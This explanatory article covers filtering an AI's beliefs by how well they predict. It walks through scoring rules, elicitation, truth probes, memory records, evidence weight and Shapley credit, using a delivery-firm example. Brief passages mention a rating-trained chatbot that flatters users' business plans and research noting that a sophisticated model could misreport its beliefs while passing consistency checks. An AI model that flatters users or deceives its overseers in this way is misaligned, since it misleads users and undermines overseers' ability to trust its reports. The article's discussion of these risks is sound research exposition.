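# Filtering an AI's beliefs by how well they predict

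## What it means to filter an AI's beliefs by prediction

Filtering by prediction is a proposed method for deciding which of the claims an AI system has absorbed should keep guiding it. The method comes from science and treats each claim as a hypothesis. Someone, or the system itself, works out what the claim implies about things not yet observed, then checks those implications. They keep the claim if it improves the system's predictions, narrow it if it holds only in some cases, and retire it if it makes the predictions worse or has no effect on them. A retired claim no longer guides what the system expects and does, but the record of the evidence stays on file in case retiring it was a mistake.

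Learning systems need a filter like this because their usual training does not directly sort true claims from false ones. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing, much of which is wrong. For example, many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, so a model that predicts human writing well has to predict that people will write it again. Later training corrects some of these errors by grading the model's answers, but the grades depend on what the graders believe unless a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.

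The text a model learns from also contains contradictions. Astronomy books from before 2006 count nine planets and later ones count eight. A good model has learnt to say eight, but on thousands of less famous reversals, in medicine or local law, its answer can depend on how the question is worded. Other claims are idle, meaning that the model repeats them but would expect the same things about the world without them.

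Learning from experience causes errors of its own. Suppose a delivery robot takes the river path once, finds it flooded, and avoids it from then on. It will keep treating the path as flooded even after the water recedes, because it never goes back to check.

### The basic terms

A *belief* here is a claim about the world that a system treats as true to some degree. It may be stored in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a written record such as a file of notes, or expressed as a probability when the system is asked. The term does not imply that the system is conscious. A *worldview* is all of a system's beliefs and the links between them. The *world model* is the part of the system that forecasts what will happen next, or what would happen after an action. A system's worldview and world model can disagree. For example, a robot may catch a ball well while its language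 component makes false claims about physics.

A *prediction* is a statement, with a probability attached, about an outcome that the system does not yet know and that somebody can later check. The outcome can be in the past, such as last year's rainfall in a town the system has no data on.

"Coherence" needs more care, because people use the word for three different properties.

- Consistency means that no beliefs contradict each other. A system that holds both that a bridge is open and that it is closed fails this.
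- Probabilistic coherence means that the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability. A system that gives rain tomorrow 0.8 and no rain tomorrow 0.3 has broken them, as the two must add up to 1.
- Mutual support means that the beliefs make one another more likely. Wet streets, open umbrellas and a falling barometer hang together in this way. The height of Everest and the price of eggs do not, though nothing in them conflicts.

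A worldview can have all three properties and still be wrong. A well-developed conspiracy theory, for example, contains no contradictions, and its parts support each other.

### Grading a forecast

To find out whether a belief improves predictions, we need a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one of the two commonly used rules in 1950 for weather forecasts, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the other in 1952. Let *p* be the probability stated for an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

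Brier score = (*p* − *o*)², where lower is better.

Log score = ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, where higher is better.

Take a forecast of 0.8 for rain tomorrow:

| Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| It stays dry | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

(Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles these numbers. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version they have.)

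Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the chance of rain is 0.8, a forecaster who states 0.8 can expect a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging to 0.7 worsens the expected score to 0.17. The log score also penalises both departures. The rules differ most on confident mistakes, for which the log score's penalty has no limit.

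*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about eight in ten of the claims a calibrated system puts at 0.8 come true. Calibration is useful but not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little help, with an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster has learnt that a dark western sky makes rain more likely, and says 0.8 on two days in every seven and 0.1 on the other five. If both probabilities are calibrated, the average score falls to 0.11. This improvement of 0.10 is the predictive value of the belief about the sky, under this score and for this set of questions.

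### Where the idea comes from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, gave an early version in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Peirce advised finding out what a concept means by listing the practical effects one would expect if it applied. Calling a diamond hard, for example, means expecting that most other things will not scratch it. If two claims lead to the same expectations in every case, they differ only in wording.

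Peirce was writing about meaning. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, also required a theory to risk being wrong. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934) Popper argued that a theory belongs to science only if some possible observation would contradict it, which is called *falsifiability*. Popper's favourite contrast was between Albert Einstein and the psychologist Alfred Adler. General relativity implied that starlight grazing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and the eclipse expeditions of 1919 could have measured a different value. Adler traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, which could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and, equally well, a man who dies trying to save the child. Popper counted this as a weakness, because no behaviour could have contradicted the account. Filtering by prediction also requires beliefs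 to risk being wrong. But Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable, whereas a filter that works with probabilities raises or lowers them with the evidence, so one failed prediction need not rule out a belief.

The version best known among people who work on AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), which proposed that a belief should constrain what one expects to experience, and that one should "evict" a belief that does not. The rule allows beliefs about things other than sensations, if they help predict experiences. In Yudkowsky's example, someone drops a bowling ball from a roof. To work out that the crash will come about five seconds later, a listener must believe both that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second squared and that the building is about 120 metres tall.

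Yudkowsky contrasts this with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought fire released. In his simplified telling, believers used phlogiston to explain each fire after seeing it but could not use it to predict anything beforehand. Another example is an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, whom a professor calls "retropositional". The professor can explain the term only with another term that leads straight back to it. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect to each other but not to anything anyone could observe. Some philosophers object that the rule would reject meaningful claims that cannot be tested.

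The Wilkinsen case is especially awkward for language models. A student who memorises the label can pass the quiz, and a model that has learned it will better predict the next word in essays about Wilkinsen. The belief therefore helps predict what critics write, but not what a reader will find in the novels. Whoever applies the filter needs to choose which questions count before concluding that a belief predicts nothing.

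### True, predictive, useful

Three properties of a belief are easy to confuse. A belief is true if the world is as the belief describes it. It is useful for prediction if it improves the system's forecasts. It is useful for achieving goals if acting on it brings about what the system or its owner wants.

Truth, predictive success and usefulness often coincide, which is why the method might work, but each can occur without the others. A true belief about the exact number of tiles on a particular roof improves almost no forecasts. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the universe, yet it gave serviceable positions for the planets for over a thousand years. A chatbot trained on users' ratings may earn higher ratings by treating every user's business plan as promising, though that belief is false and would produce terrible forecasts of which businesses survive. The pragmatist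 William James came close to defining truth as what works. Filtering by prediction does not need that definition, because it treats predictive success only as fallible evidence of truth.

### A plan without a test

Elon Musk's June 2025 plan for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, started from the same complaint about training data. Musk wrote that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true. Axios reported that the replies included Holocaust denial, and PolitiFact found among them the claim that exposure to second-hand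 smoke is not real.

Neither Axios nor The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, which covered the same posts, reported any test for what would count as an error. Musk gave more detail in September 2025. Grok would go through a page, such as a Wikipedia article, determine "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite the page accordingly (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*). This procedure relies on Grok's own judgment of what is true. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presented it as a way of cleaning training data and quoted Musk on the large amount of computing that would go into the reasoning.

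Reasoning of this sort can catch mistakes such as a sum that does not add up or a date that conflicts with another on the same page. It is much weaker against errors that the model shares. Suppose 70% of the pages on some subject repeat a mistake, 30% correct it, and the model has absorbed the majority view. The model marks the 30% as false and rewrites them. The next model then trains on pages that all repeat the mistake, without the disagreement that might have alerted someone. Filtering by prediction would instead mean working out what each view predicts and making observations to test those predictions.

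Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, went online on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Paoli noted that many of them carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. Built In's *Elon Musk Just Released His Own 'Anti-Woke' Wikipedia* reported that Musk had implied it would help to train Grok. Readers could suggest corrections, and Grok ruled on them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles with at least one suggested edit and found that Grok's own automated accounts had made 57.8% of the requests, so Grok was often ruling on its own suggestions.

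DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had not accepted or rejected any corrections after late April 2026, and that 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, sold shares to the public on 12 June. Users began pointing this out the next day, but the SpaceX article still did not mention it when the two researchers checked. The halt affected articles on football clubs as much as those on politicians, so it looks as if somebody switched the process off, and it is not evidence of how well Grok judges facts. It does show how easily a store of claims goes stale when no outside event forces a revision. Anyone who had used the claim "SpaceX is a private company" to predict, for example, that no stock exchange would quote a price for it would have seen that prediction fail in June. By 1 October Grokipedia was accepting edits again and had released version 0.3,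 according to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

It is not publicly known whether xAI ever carried out the retraining. The company, by then renamed SpacexAI, described its training data in *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6. The main source is still publicly available material from the internet. According to the summary, the company's own models, including Grok 4.3, also generated synthetic training data for purposes such as covering subjects and languages with few examples. The summary mentions no rewritten corpus, but it is general enough that it could have left one out.

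### The order of work

The main step in filtering by prediction is the missing test of how well a belief predicts, and the steps around it follow a fixed order. For example, a system that orders stock for a café might have picked up the belief that rain is bad for business.

1. Write the belief down in a form that can fail. "Rain is bad for business" becomes "on days with more than 5 mm of rain before noon, the café sells at least 15% fewer cold drinks than on dry days in the same week".
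2. Define the measure before looking at any results: which forecasts count, over what period, and under which scoring rule. Here it might be the log score on daily sales forecasts for the next 60 days.
3. Test the belief on days whose sales could not have shaped it, comparing the forecasts made with it and without it.
4. If the forecasts miss, work out what to blame. The belief may be false, or a helper assumption may have failed, that is, a further claim the prediction depended on. The rain gauge may have been broken, or the café may have closed early.
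5. Check the surviving belief against the others the system holds, such as a belief that wet weather drives people indoors from the park and into the café.

The system checks coherence last because that check can only compare beliefs with each other. If it had checked coherence first, it might have dropped the belief about cold drinks because it conflicted with the one about the park, before anyone had tested either.

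## Writing a belief down so that it can fail a test

The café's belief about rain was easy to rewrite because it was already a sentence. Much of what a system believes isn't written down as sentences, so we first have to find out what the system treats as true.

Suppose a haulage firm uses a language model to forecast late deliveries. Its trucks leave a depot, cross a river bridge and supply shops in the town on the other side. For each departure the system gives a probability that the truck will be late, which the firm defines as arriving more than 15 minutes after the promised time. The system holds four beliefs:

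- Rain delays trucks.
- Wet roads delay trucks.
- Fridays are unlucky.
- A bridge closure stops the route.

The firm could discover these by asking the system, by examining the network's internal activity, or by reading notes that the system keeps.

### Asking the system

Asking a model what it believes is easy, and it works even when the firm has no access to the model's weights. Capable models also give informative answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers on a case and used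 that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one plainly stated probability provided more than 90% of this predictive power. Weak models did much worse, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was framed as a bet.

The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the reasoning texts, which is a good reason to ask more than once, in fresh conversations.

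A stated probability can leave out information that the model uses. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of an illness and for a diagnosis. If the probability captured everything the model had picked up about the patient, also knowing the diagnosis would not help predict whether the patient was ill. It did help for every model in every task, though usually only a little. Adding the diagnosis to the probability improved the Brier score by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) similarly reports that a model's stated chances of making a choice differed from those implied by its actual choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that checks like these cannot rule out deliberate deception,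 because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Reading the network's internal activity

A model's internal activity can show when a statement is only a performance. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light. They then applied a *truth probe*, a small classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using only the numbers inside the network. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the training moved the score of the characters' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by such claims just 14% of the time. Similarly, a delivery system told to talk like an old truck driver might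 say that Fridays are unlucky and still forecast Fridays like any other day.

It is hard to know what a probe has found. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

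Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the system very probably has true beliefs. This rules out internal patterns that have little to do with the facts. Although the aim is to find false beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein want a probe to work on settled questions before anyone trusts it on doubtful ones. Accuracy alone is not enough. The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that sorted common facts with over 80% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, about what random guessing would achieve.

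A coherence check would have caught that failure. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high reading, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and rewording a sentence should not change its reading. The method should also work on combinations of sentences. These checks rule out patterns that follow the wording, but a coherent probe may still be detecting what people say rather than what is true, because "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" under such checks.

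Uniformity requires the same way of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Without it, a probe's success on claims about cities is no reason to trust it on claims about trucks. This matters because a filter needs readings on claims whose answers nobody has yet. Current evidence is discouraging. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities at each layer (processing stage) of Llama 3.1 8B. Some early-layer probes got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, though probes in the middle layers handled them well. The truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers, and telling the model to judge correctness also changed the probes.

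Use means that the system relies on the state when producing its output, so information in the network that has no effect on the output does not count. To test for use, researchers edit the state from "true" to "false" and see whether the answers change. The delivery firm can run a cruder check from outside by changing only the date on a job, from Thursday to Friday. If the forecast stays the same, the belief about Fridays is not guiding that forecast, regardless of what the system says about luck.

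Newer tools, such as the one in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translate internal activity into ordinary English. A sentence is easier to understand than a probe's score, but it may sound more certain than it should. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) studied models trained to describe another model's activity and found that asking them for a confidence figure gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, the best measure of confidence was agreement among 20 samples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a problem with earlier attempts to label parts of a network. A label can predict when a part is active because it describes something correlated with what that part does, and then fail when the data change.

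### Keeping a written record

People can read, date and correct a written record without any special tools. In *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, each entry holds a claim, a label marking it as fact or hypothesis, a confidence between 0 and 1, dates, and pointers to the conversations behind it. Such pointers help when a forecast fails. *EvoSCM* (2026) argues that it is hard to work out which assumption caused the failure when beliefs are scattered through reasoning and summaries.

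A record misses whatever the model absorbed in training and never wrote down. It may also have less influence than readers suppose. In PreCoMem, the confidence figures only affect which entries the system retrieves first. The model that writes the replies never receives them, so a retrieved guess held at 0.3 is presented to it in the same way as a near-certainty.

Memory systems also tend to drop uncertainty when they shorten their notes. For example, "Fridays are unlucky (a driver's joke)" becomes "Fridays are unlucky". In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims with the doubt in brackets and again with it in a labelled field, then had models compress them severely. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56% and 41%. Kwon's format has separate fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and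 the date when it held. Labels help, but under tight limits they still fail often enough that the original notes are worth keeping.

Leaving out uncertainty can stop a system from correcting itself. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that records a failed call to an outside program as a flat fact and then never tries that program again. Storing several possible explanations for the failure, each with a probability, gives the agent a reason to retry. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents did better with a record of where unseen objects might be than with a record of only what they had seen.

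### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Even a stated probability leaves out how far new evidence should move it, which a filter also needs. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's *content*, the prediction it gives now, from its *weight*, the number of new observations it is worth.

The study uses a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate should rise to 0.6, but the second only to 0.51.

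Li and colleagues gave nine models, ranging from 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of the tosses or a summary of the counts. They then added new tosses and asked for a fresh estimate. By varying the share of heads in the old and new evidence, they measured how strongly the final estimate followed each. If *a* is the effect of the old evidence, *S* the effect of the new, and *m* the number of new tosses, then the weight is

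*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. Across the nine models, *w* ranged from 20 to 53 when the old tosses were given as a record, and from 9 to 151 when they were given as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

In the most direct comparison, which used six of the models, Li and colleagues picked cases where the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate from the summary then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the record. In a fifth, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far as the estimate from the summary. Only in the sixth did the two estimates move by similar amounts.

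Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without a count of the evidence behind it, and work out how much that evidence should weigh by re-reading the text in front of them. Two further results fit this account. First, when the researchers installed a belief by editing internal activity, with no supporting text, 16 new tosses largely erased it in two small models, but a neutral passage about a library did not. A third model, with a different architecture, kept the belief. Second, when three models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote out the counts and added the new tosses. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form, and the answer followed the written total even when the model had miscounted.

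Coin tosses are a simple case, and some newer commercial models do better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. A filter should still store the counts. Suppose the delivery system puts the chance of lateness at 0.2 in rain, after 9 of 48 trucks were late, and at 0.2 on Fridays, after 1 of 8 was late. By the coin formula, 16 more punctual trucks in each group should lower the rain figure to 0.15 and the Friday figure to 0.08. Storing only "0.2" loses this difference. Ordinary code can do the updating, so the filter doesn't rely on the model to weigh the counts correctly.

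### Condition, action, result

A belief becomes testable when it has the form "under condition C, action A produces observable result Y". The action might be sending out a truck or taking a measurement. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent built around such claims, which a test can support, contradict or leave undecided. A testable claim must also state where and when it applies and what result would count against it. Whoever runs the test must fix both before seeing any results.

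For the delivery system, the action is sending a truck from the depot to the town, and the scope is weekday departures over the coming year.

| Belief | Condition | Expected result | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain delays trucks | The depot's gauge shows at least 1 mm of rain in the hour before departure | Trucks are late about 10 percentage points more often than on dry roads | A gap below 5 points |
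| Wet roads delay trucks | The road sensor reads "wet", but the gauge shows no rain in the hour before departure | Trucks are late about 10 points more often than on dry roads | A gap below 5 points |
| Fridays are unlucky | The truck leaves on a Friday | Trucks are late about 10 points more often than from Monday to Thursday of the same week | A gap below 5 points |
| A bridge closure stops the route | The city closes the bridge to all vehicles for the whole trip | Every truck is late | One truck arrives on time |

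The claims about rain, wet roads and Fridays are statistical, so the firm also has to decide how many trucks to count. Suppose it compares 400 departures that meet the condition with 400 that do not. If trucks are late 10% of the time on dry roads and 20% in rain, the measured gap would fall below 5 points by chance in about one test in 40. If rain made no difference, the gap would reach 5 points in about one test in 100. These figures assume that departures are independent, but trucks leaving on the same wet morning share the same traffic, so each group of 400 should come from many days. If the gauge breaks or too little rain falls, the test is inconclusive and the belief keeps its current standing.

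The original wording made each belief hard to refute. It set no minimum amount of rain, so the system could count drizzle as rain when trucks ran late and ignore it when they ran on time. It also set no minimum length for "delays", so one lost minute would count as confirmation. Because rain wets the road, most rainy departures fit both weather beliefs equally well. The table therefore tests wet roads after the rain has stopped.

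"Unlucky" is the vaguest word of the four. A late truck, a flat tyre or a rude customer could all confirm it, and if a Friday went well, someone could still say the luck would have been worse without a careful driver. The version in the table covers only lateness. If Fridays do turn out worse, weekend traffic may be the reason, so the result would not be evidence of a curse.

A "closure" might mean one lane or the whole bridge, and "stops" might mean that no truck gets through or that trucks take a long detour. The system forecasts lateness, so the firm took the belief to mean that every truck is late when the whole bridge is closed. One truck arriving on time would count against that claim, but the firm may wait months for a full closure to test it.

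## Deciding what counts as useful for prediction

The delivery firm now has four beliefs that could fail a test, but a belief can pass and still add nothing to the forecasts. How much a belief adds depends on five choices: the scoring rule, the questions and their weights, the time horizon, the amount of computing required, and the other beliefs the system holds. Changing any of them can make a valuable belief look worthless, even if the trucks and weather stay the same.

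Suppose the firm sends one truck a day and rain matters much more than the firm's test assumed. It rains on 25% of days, and the truck is late on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The truck is therefore late on 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of all days.

A system that knows nothing about rain should give lateness a probability of 0.35 every morning. A system that checks the rain gauge should say 0.8 or 0.2. To compare them, take the log score with logarithms to base 2, which puts it in units called bits. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* can expect to lose

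*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This is 0.93 bits for a forecast of 0.35, and 0.72 bits for a forecast of either 0.8 or 0.2. Knowing about rain therefore reduces it by about 0.21 bits a day. The remaining 0.72 bits come from causes of lateness unrelated to rain.

### The scoring rule

Suppose another system holds a cruder belief, that rain decides everything. It gives lateness 0.99 on rainy days and 0.01 on dry ones.

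| Belief about rain | Forecast, rainy / dry | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score in bits (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.228 | −0.93 |
| Rain makes lateness likelier | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.160 | −0.72 |
| Rain decides everything | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.196 | −1.34 |

A filter using the Brier score would keep the crude belief, which scores better than no belief. A filter using the log score would drop it, because it is wrong one day in five and the 6.6-bit penalty for each miss makes it score much worse than no belief. If the system had assigned probabilities of 1 and 0 instead, a single miss would have made its log score infinitely bad, while its average Brier score would only have risen to 0.2.

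Both rules are proper, so neither is a mistake. The log score suits a firm that fears confident errors. The Brier score limits how much one unusual day can affect the result, which helps when there are few days to judge by. Counting correct yes-or-no answers would be a poor substitute for either, because the crude belief and the careful one both get 80% of days right.

The crude belief is right that rain delays trucks, and only its probabilities are wrong. Before comparing beliefs, the firm should therefore re-estimate each one's probabilities, using data it won't use for the test. Otherwise it may reject a sound belief because of a badly chosen number.

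### Questions, horizon and cost

Like the professor's label for Wilkinsen's novels, "Fridays are unlucky" may help to predict only what people write, in this case what a superstitious driver puts in the logbook. The firm therefore has to decide how much each question counts. If *w* is the weight the firm gives to a question, then the value of a belief is

the sum over all questions of *w* × (average score with the belief − average score without it).

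What counts as useful depends heavily on how the questions are weighted. Weighting each question by how often it comes up favours whatever is common or easy to record, even though it seems neutral. If the firm asks whether the truck was late at the bridge, at the ring road and at the shop, it nearly triples the weight given to the weather without learning much more. Giving broad subjects equal weight avoids that problem, but then someone has to decide what the subjects are.

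A belief's usefulness also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. The morning's rain helps to forecast that day's truck but is almost no help with a particular truck next month. The belief that the bridge's bearings are wearing out is no use for forecasting this week but may be very useful for forecasting five years ahead.

A short test can also miss a rare event. If the city closes the bridge one day in 1,000, a 60-day test has a 94% chance of including no closure. The measured value of the bridge belief would then be zero, even though the test never measured how useful the belief is when the bridge closes.

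Whether a belief is useful also depends on the time and computation it takes to use. A traffic simulation might raise the value of the morning's data from 0.21 to 0.25 bits, but if it takes six hours and the truck leaves in one, the firm can't use it. Yilun Xu and colleagues built such limits into the definition of information in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). They define usable information as how much a piece of data improves the best forecast that a given class of predictors can make. By the ordinary definition, an encrypted copy of tomorrow's delivery log contains all the information in the log, but it has no usable information for a predictor that can't break the code.

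### What the other beliefs already cover

The marginal predictive value of a belief is how much worse the forecasts get when that belief goes and the others stay. If *B* is everything the system believes and *S* is its average score, the marginal predictive value of belief *b* is

*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B* without *b*).

Suppose the roads are wet on every rainy day and on no other day, and the system holds both "rain delays trucks" and "wet roads delay trucks". Removing only the belief about rain causes no loss, because the system can still use the road sensor to determine when to predict 0.8. Removing only the belief about wet roads also causes no loss. A filter that tested each belief separately would therefore delete both, causing a loss of 0.21 bits a day.

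The remedy is to remove one belief at a time and measure the rest again after each removal. Once the wet-road belief is gone, the marginal value of the rain belief rises from zero to 0.21 bits, so the filter keeps it. These scores can't show which of the two to keep. The firm might prefer the one that is easier to check, or the simpler one. It may later need the belief it removed, because the two will give different forecasts if the city starts washing its streets at dawn.

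Two beliefs can also be useless separately but useful together. Suppose the truck takes High Street on half of days and Mill Lane on the other half, and roadworks independently block one of the two streets, each half the time. The truck is late exactly when it takes the blocked street. Knowing only the truck's route leaves the chance of lateness at one half, as does knowing only where the roadworks are. Knowing both determines whether the truck is late, which is a full bit of information. A filter that starts with no beliefs and repeatedly adds whichever one most improves prediction would stop without adding either, because neither helps on its own.

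Shapley values are a way to divide credit in both situations. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. Applied to beliefs, the method starts with none, adds them one by one, and measures how much each improves the score. It then averages each belief's improvement over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Credit to rain | Credit to wet roads |
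|---|---|---|
| Rain, then wet roads | 0.21 | 0 |
| Wet roads, then rain | 0 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.106 | 0.106 |

The credits always add up to the beliefs' combined contribution to prediction. In the roadworks case, each belief gets half a bit. Measuring the loss from removing each belief in turn from the full set would have given each one a full bit, which adds up to twice the actual total.

Shapley values show how much credit each belief deserves, but using them to decide which beliefs to delete is risky. Suppose the firm retires every belief with a credit below 0.1 bits. Rain and wet roads both survive with 0.106. Then the system adds a third equivalent belief, that trucks run late when drivers have their wipers on. Each of the three now gets 0.07, so the rule deletes them all. The calculation also grows quickly. Ten beliefs have over a thousand combinations and 20 have over a million,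 so in practice people average over a random sample of orders.

All these sums assume that the system adjusts after losing a belief. Suppose it had learned to add half the effect of rain from the gauge and half from the road sensor. If the firm deletes one belief and changes nothing else, the system will predict about 0.59 on rainy days and 0.27 on dry ones, and the deletion will seem to lose 0.05 bits a day. Once the system relearns its probabilities, the loss is zero. Relearning can be easy when beliefs are kept in a written record, but when they are in a network's weights, both removal and relearning are much harder, and a measured loss may come from damage done in removing the belief.

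### When a rare event matters most

A system that knows the bridge is closed can be nearly certain that the truck will be late. Without that belief it would say 0.35. The belief therefore saves log₂(1/0.35), or about 1.5 bits, on the day of a closure. At one closure in 1,000 days, this averages 0.0015 bits a day, about 140 times less than the belief about rain. (If the system already knows about rain, the figure rises to 0.0018, because lateness on a dry day would have surprised it more.)

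The comparison changes when the firm counts money. Suppose it pays a £100 penalty for each late delivery, and can avoid lateness on an ordinary day by paying £50 for an early start. Without knowing about rain, it expects to lose 0.35 × £100 = £35 a day, so early starts aren't worth paying for. If it knows about rain, it can pay £50 on rainy days and accept an expected penalty of £20 on dry ones. Its average cost is then £27.50 a day, so the belief about rain is worth £7.50 a day.

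Now suppose the truck carries chilled vaccines. On a day when the bridge is closed, it would sit in a queue until its £20,000 load spoiled, unless the firm paid £500 for a long detour. The truck would be late either way, but knowing about the closure saves £19,500 once in 1,000 days, or £19.50 a day. The bridge belief is now worth more than twice as much as the rain belief.

The value of a belief to decisions can never be negative under certain conditions. I. J. Good, who proposed the log score, proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let *a* be an action, *e* a possible result of looking, and *U* how good the outcome is. Then

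Σ *P*(*e*) × maxₐ E[*U* | *a*, *e*] ≥ maxₐ E[*U* | *a*].

The left side is what people can expect if they look first and then choose the best action, and the right side is what they can expect if they choose now. Looking can't lower the expectation because they can ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. It raises the expectation if some possible result would make another action better.

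The theorem assumes that gathering data takes no resources, that the decision-maker will update correctly, and that gathering the data doesn't change the outcome. The expected benefit also depends on the decision-maker's own probabilities, so a system with badly wrong beliefs can expect new data to help and then misinterpret them.

The main drawback of judging beliefs by decisions is that a belief's measured value depends on the options available. If an early start costs £90, the firm never buys one, and if it costs £10, the firm buys one every day. Knowing about rain changes neither decision, so the belief is worth nothing at either price. If a filter discarded the belief for that reason, the firm would lack it when a change in price could make it useful.

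The statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that proper scores for yes-or-no events are weighted averages over simple decisions like these. For example, if an early start were equally likely to cost any amount from £0 to £100, the rain belief would save the firm an average of £3.38 a day, which is half of the belief's improvement in the Brier score (0.0675) multiplied by £100. The Brier score weights all ratios of cost to loss equally, while the log score gives extra weight to the extremes, where a precaution costs either very little or nearly as much as the loss. Choosing a scoring rule therefore involves a judgement about what the forecasts are for.

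### Two more definitions of usefulness

A third approach drops the list of questions and counts everything in the system's future observations. In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby defined *predictive information* as the information that the past of a data stream carries about its future. If *H* is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of a stretch of data, then

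predictive information = *H*(past) + *H*(future) − *H*(past and future together).

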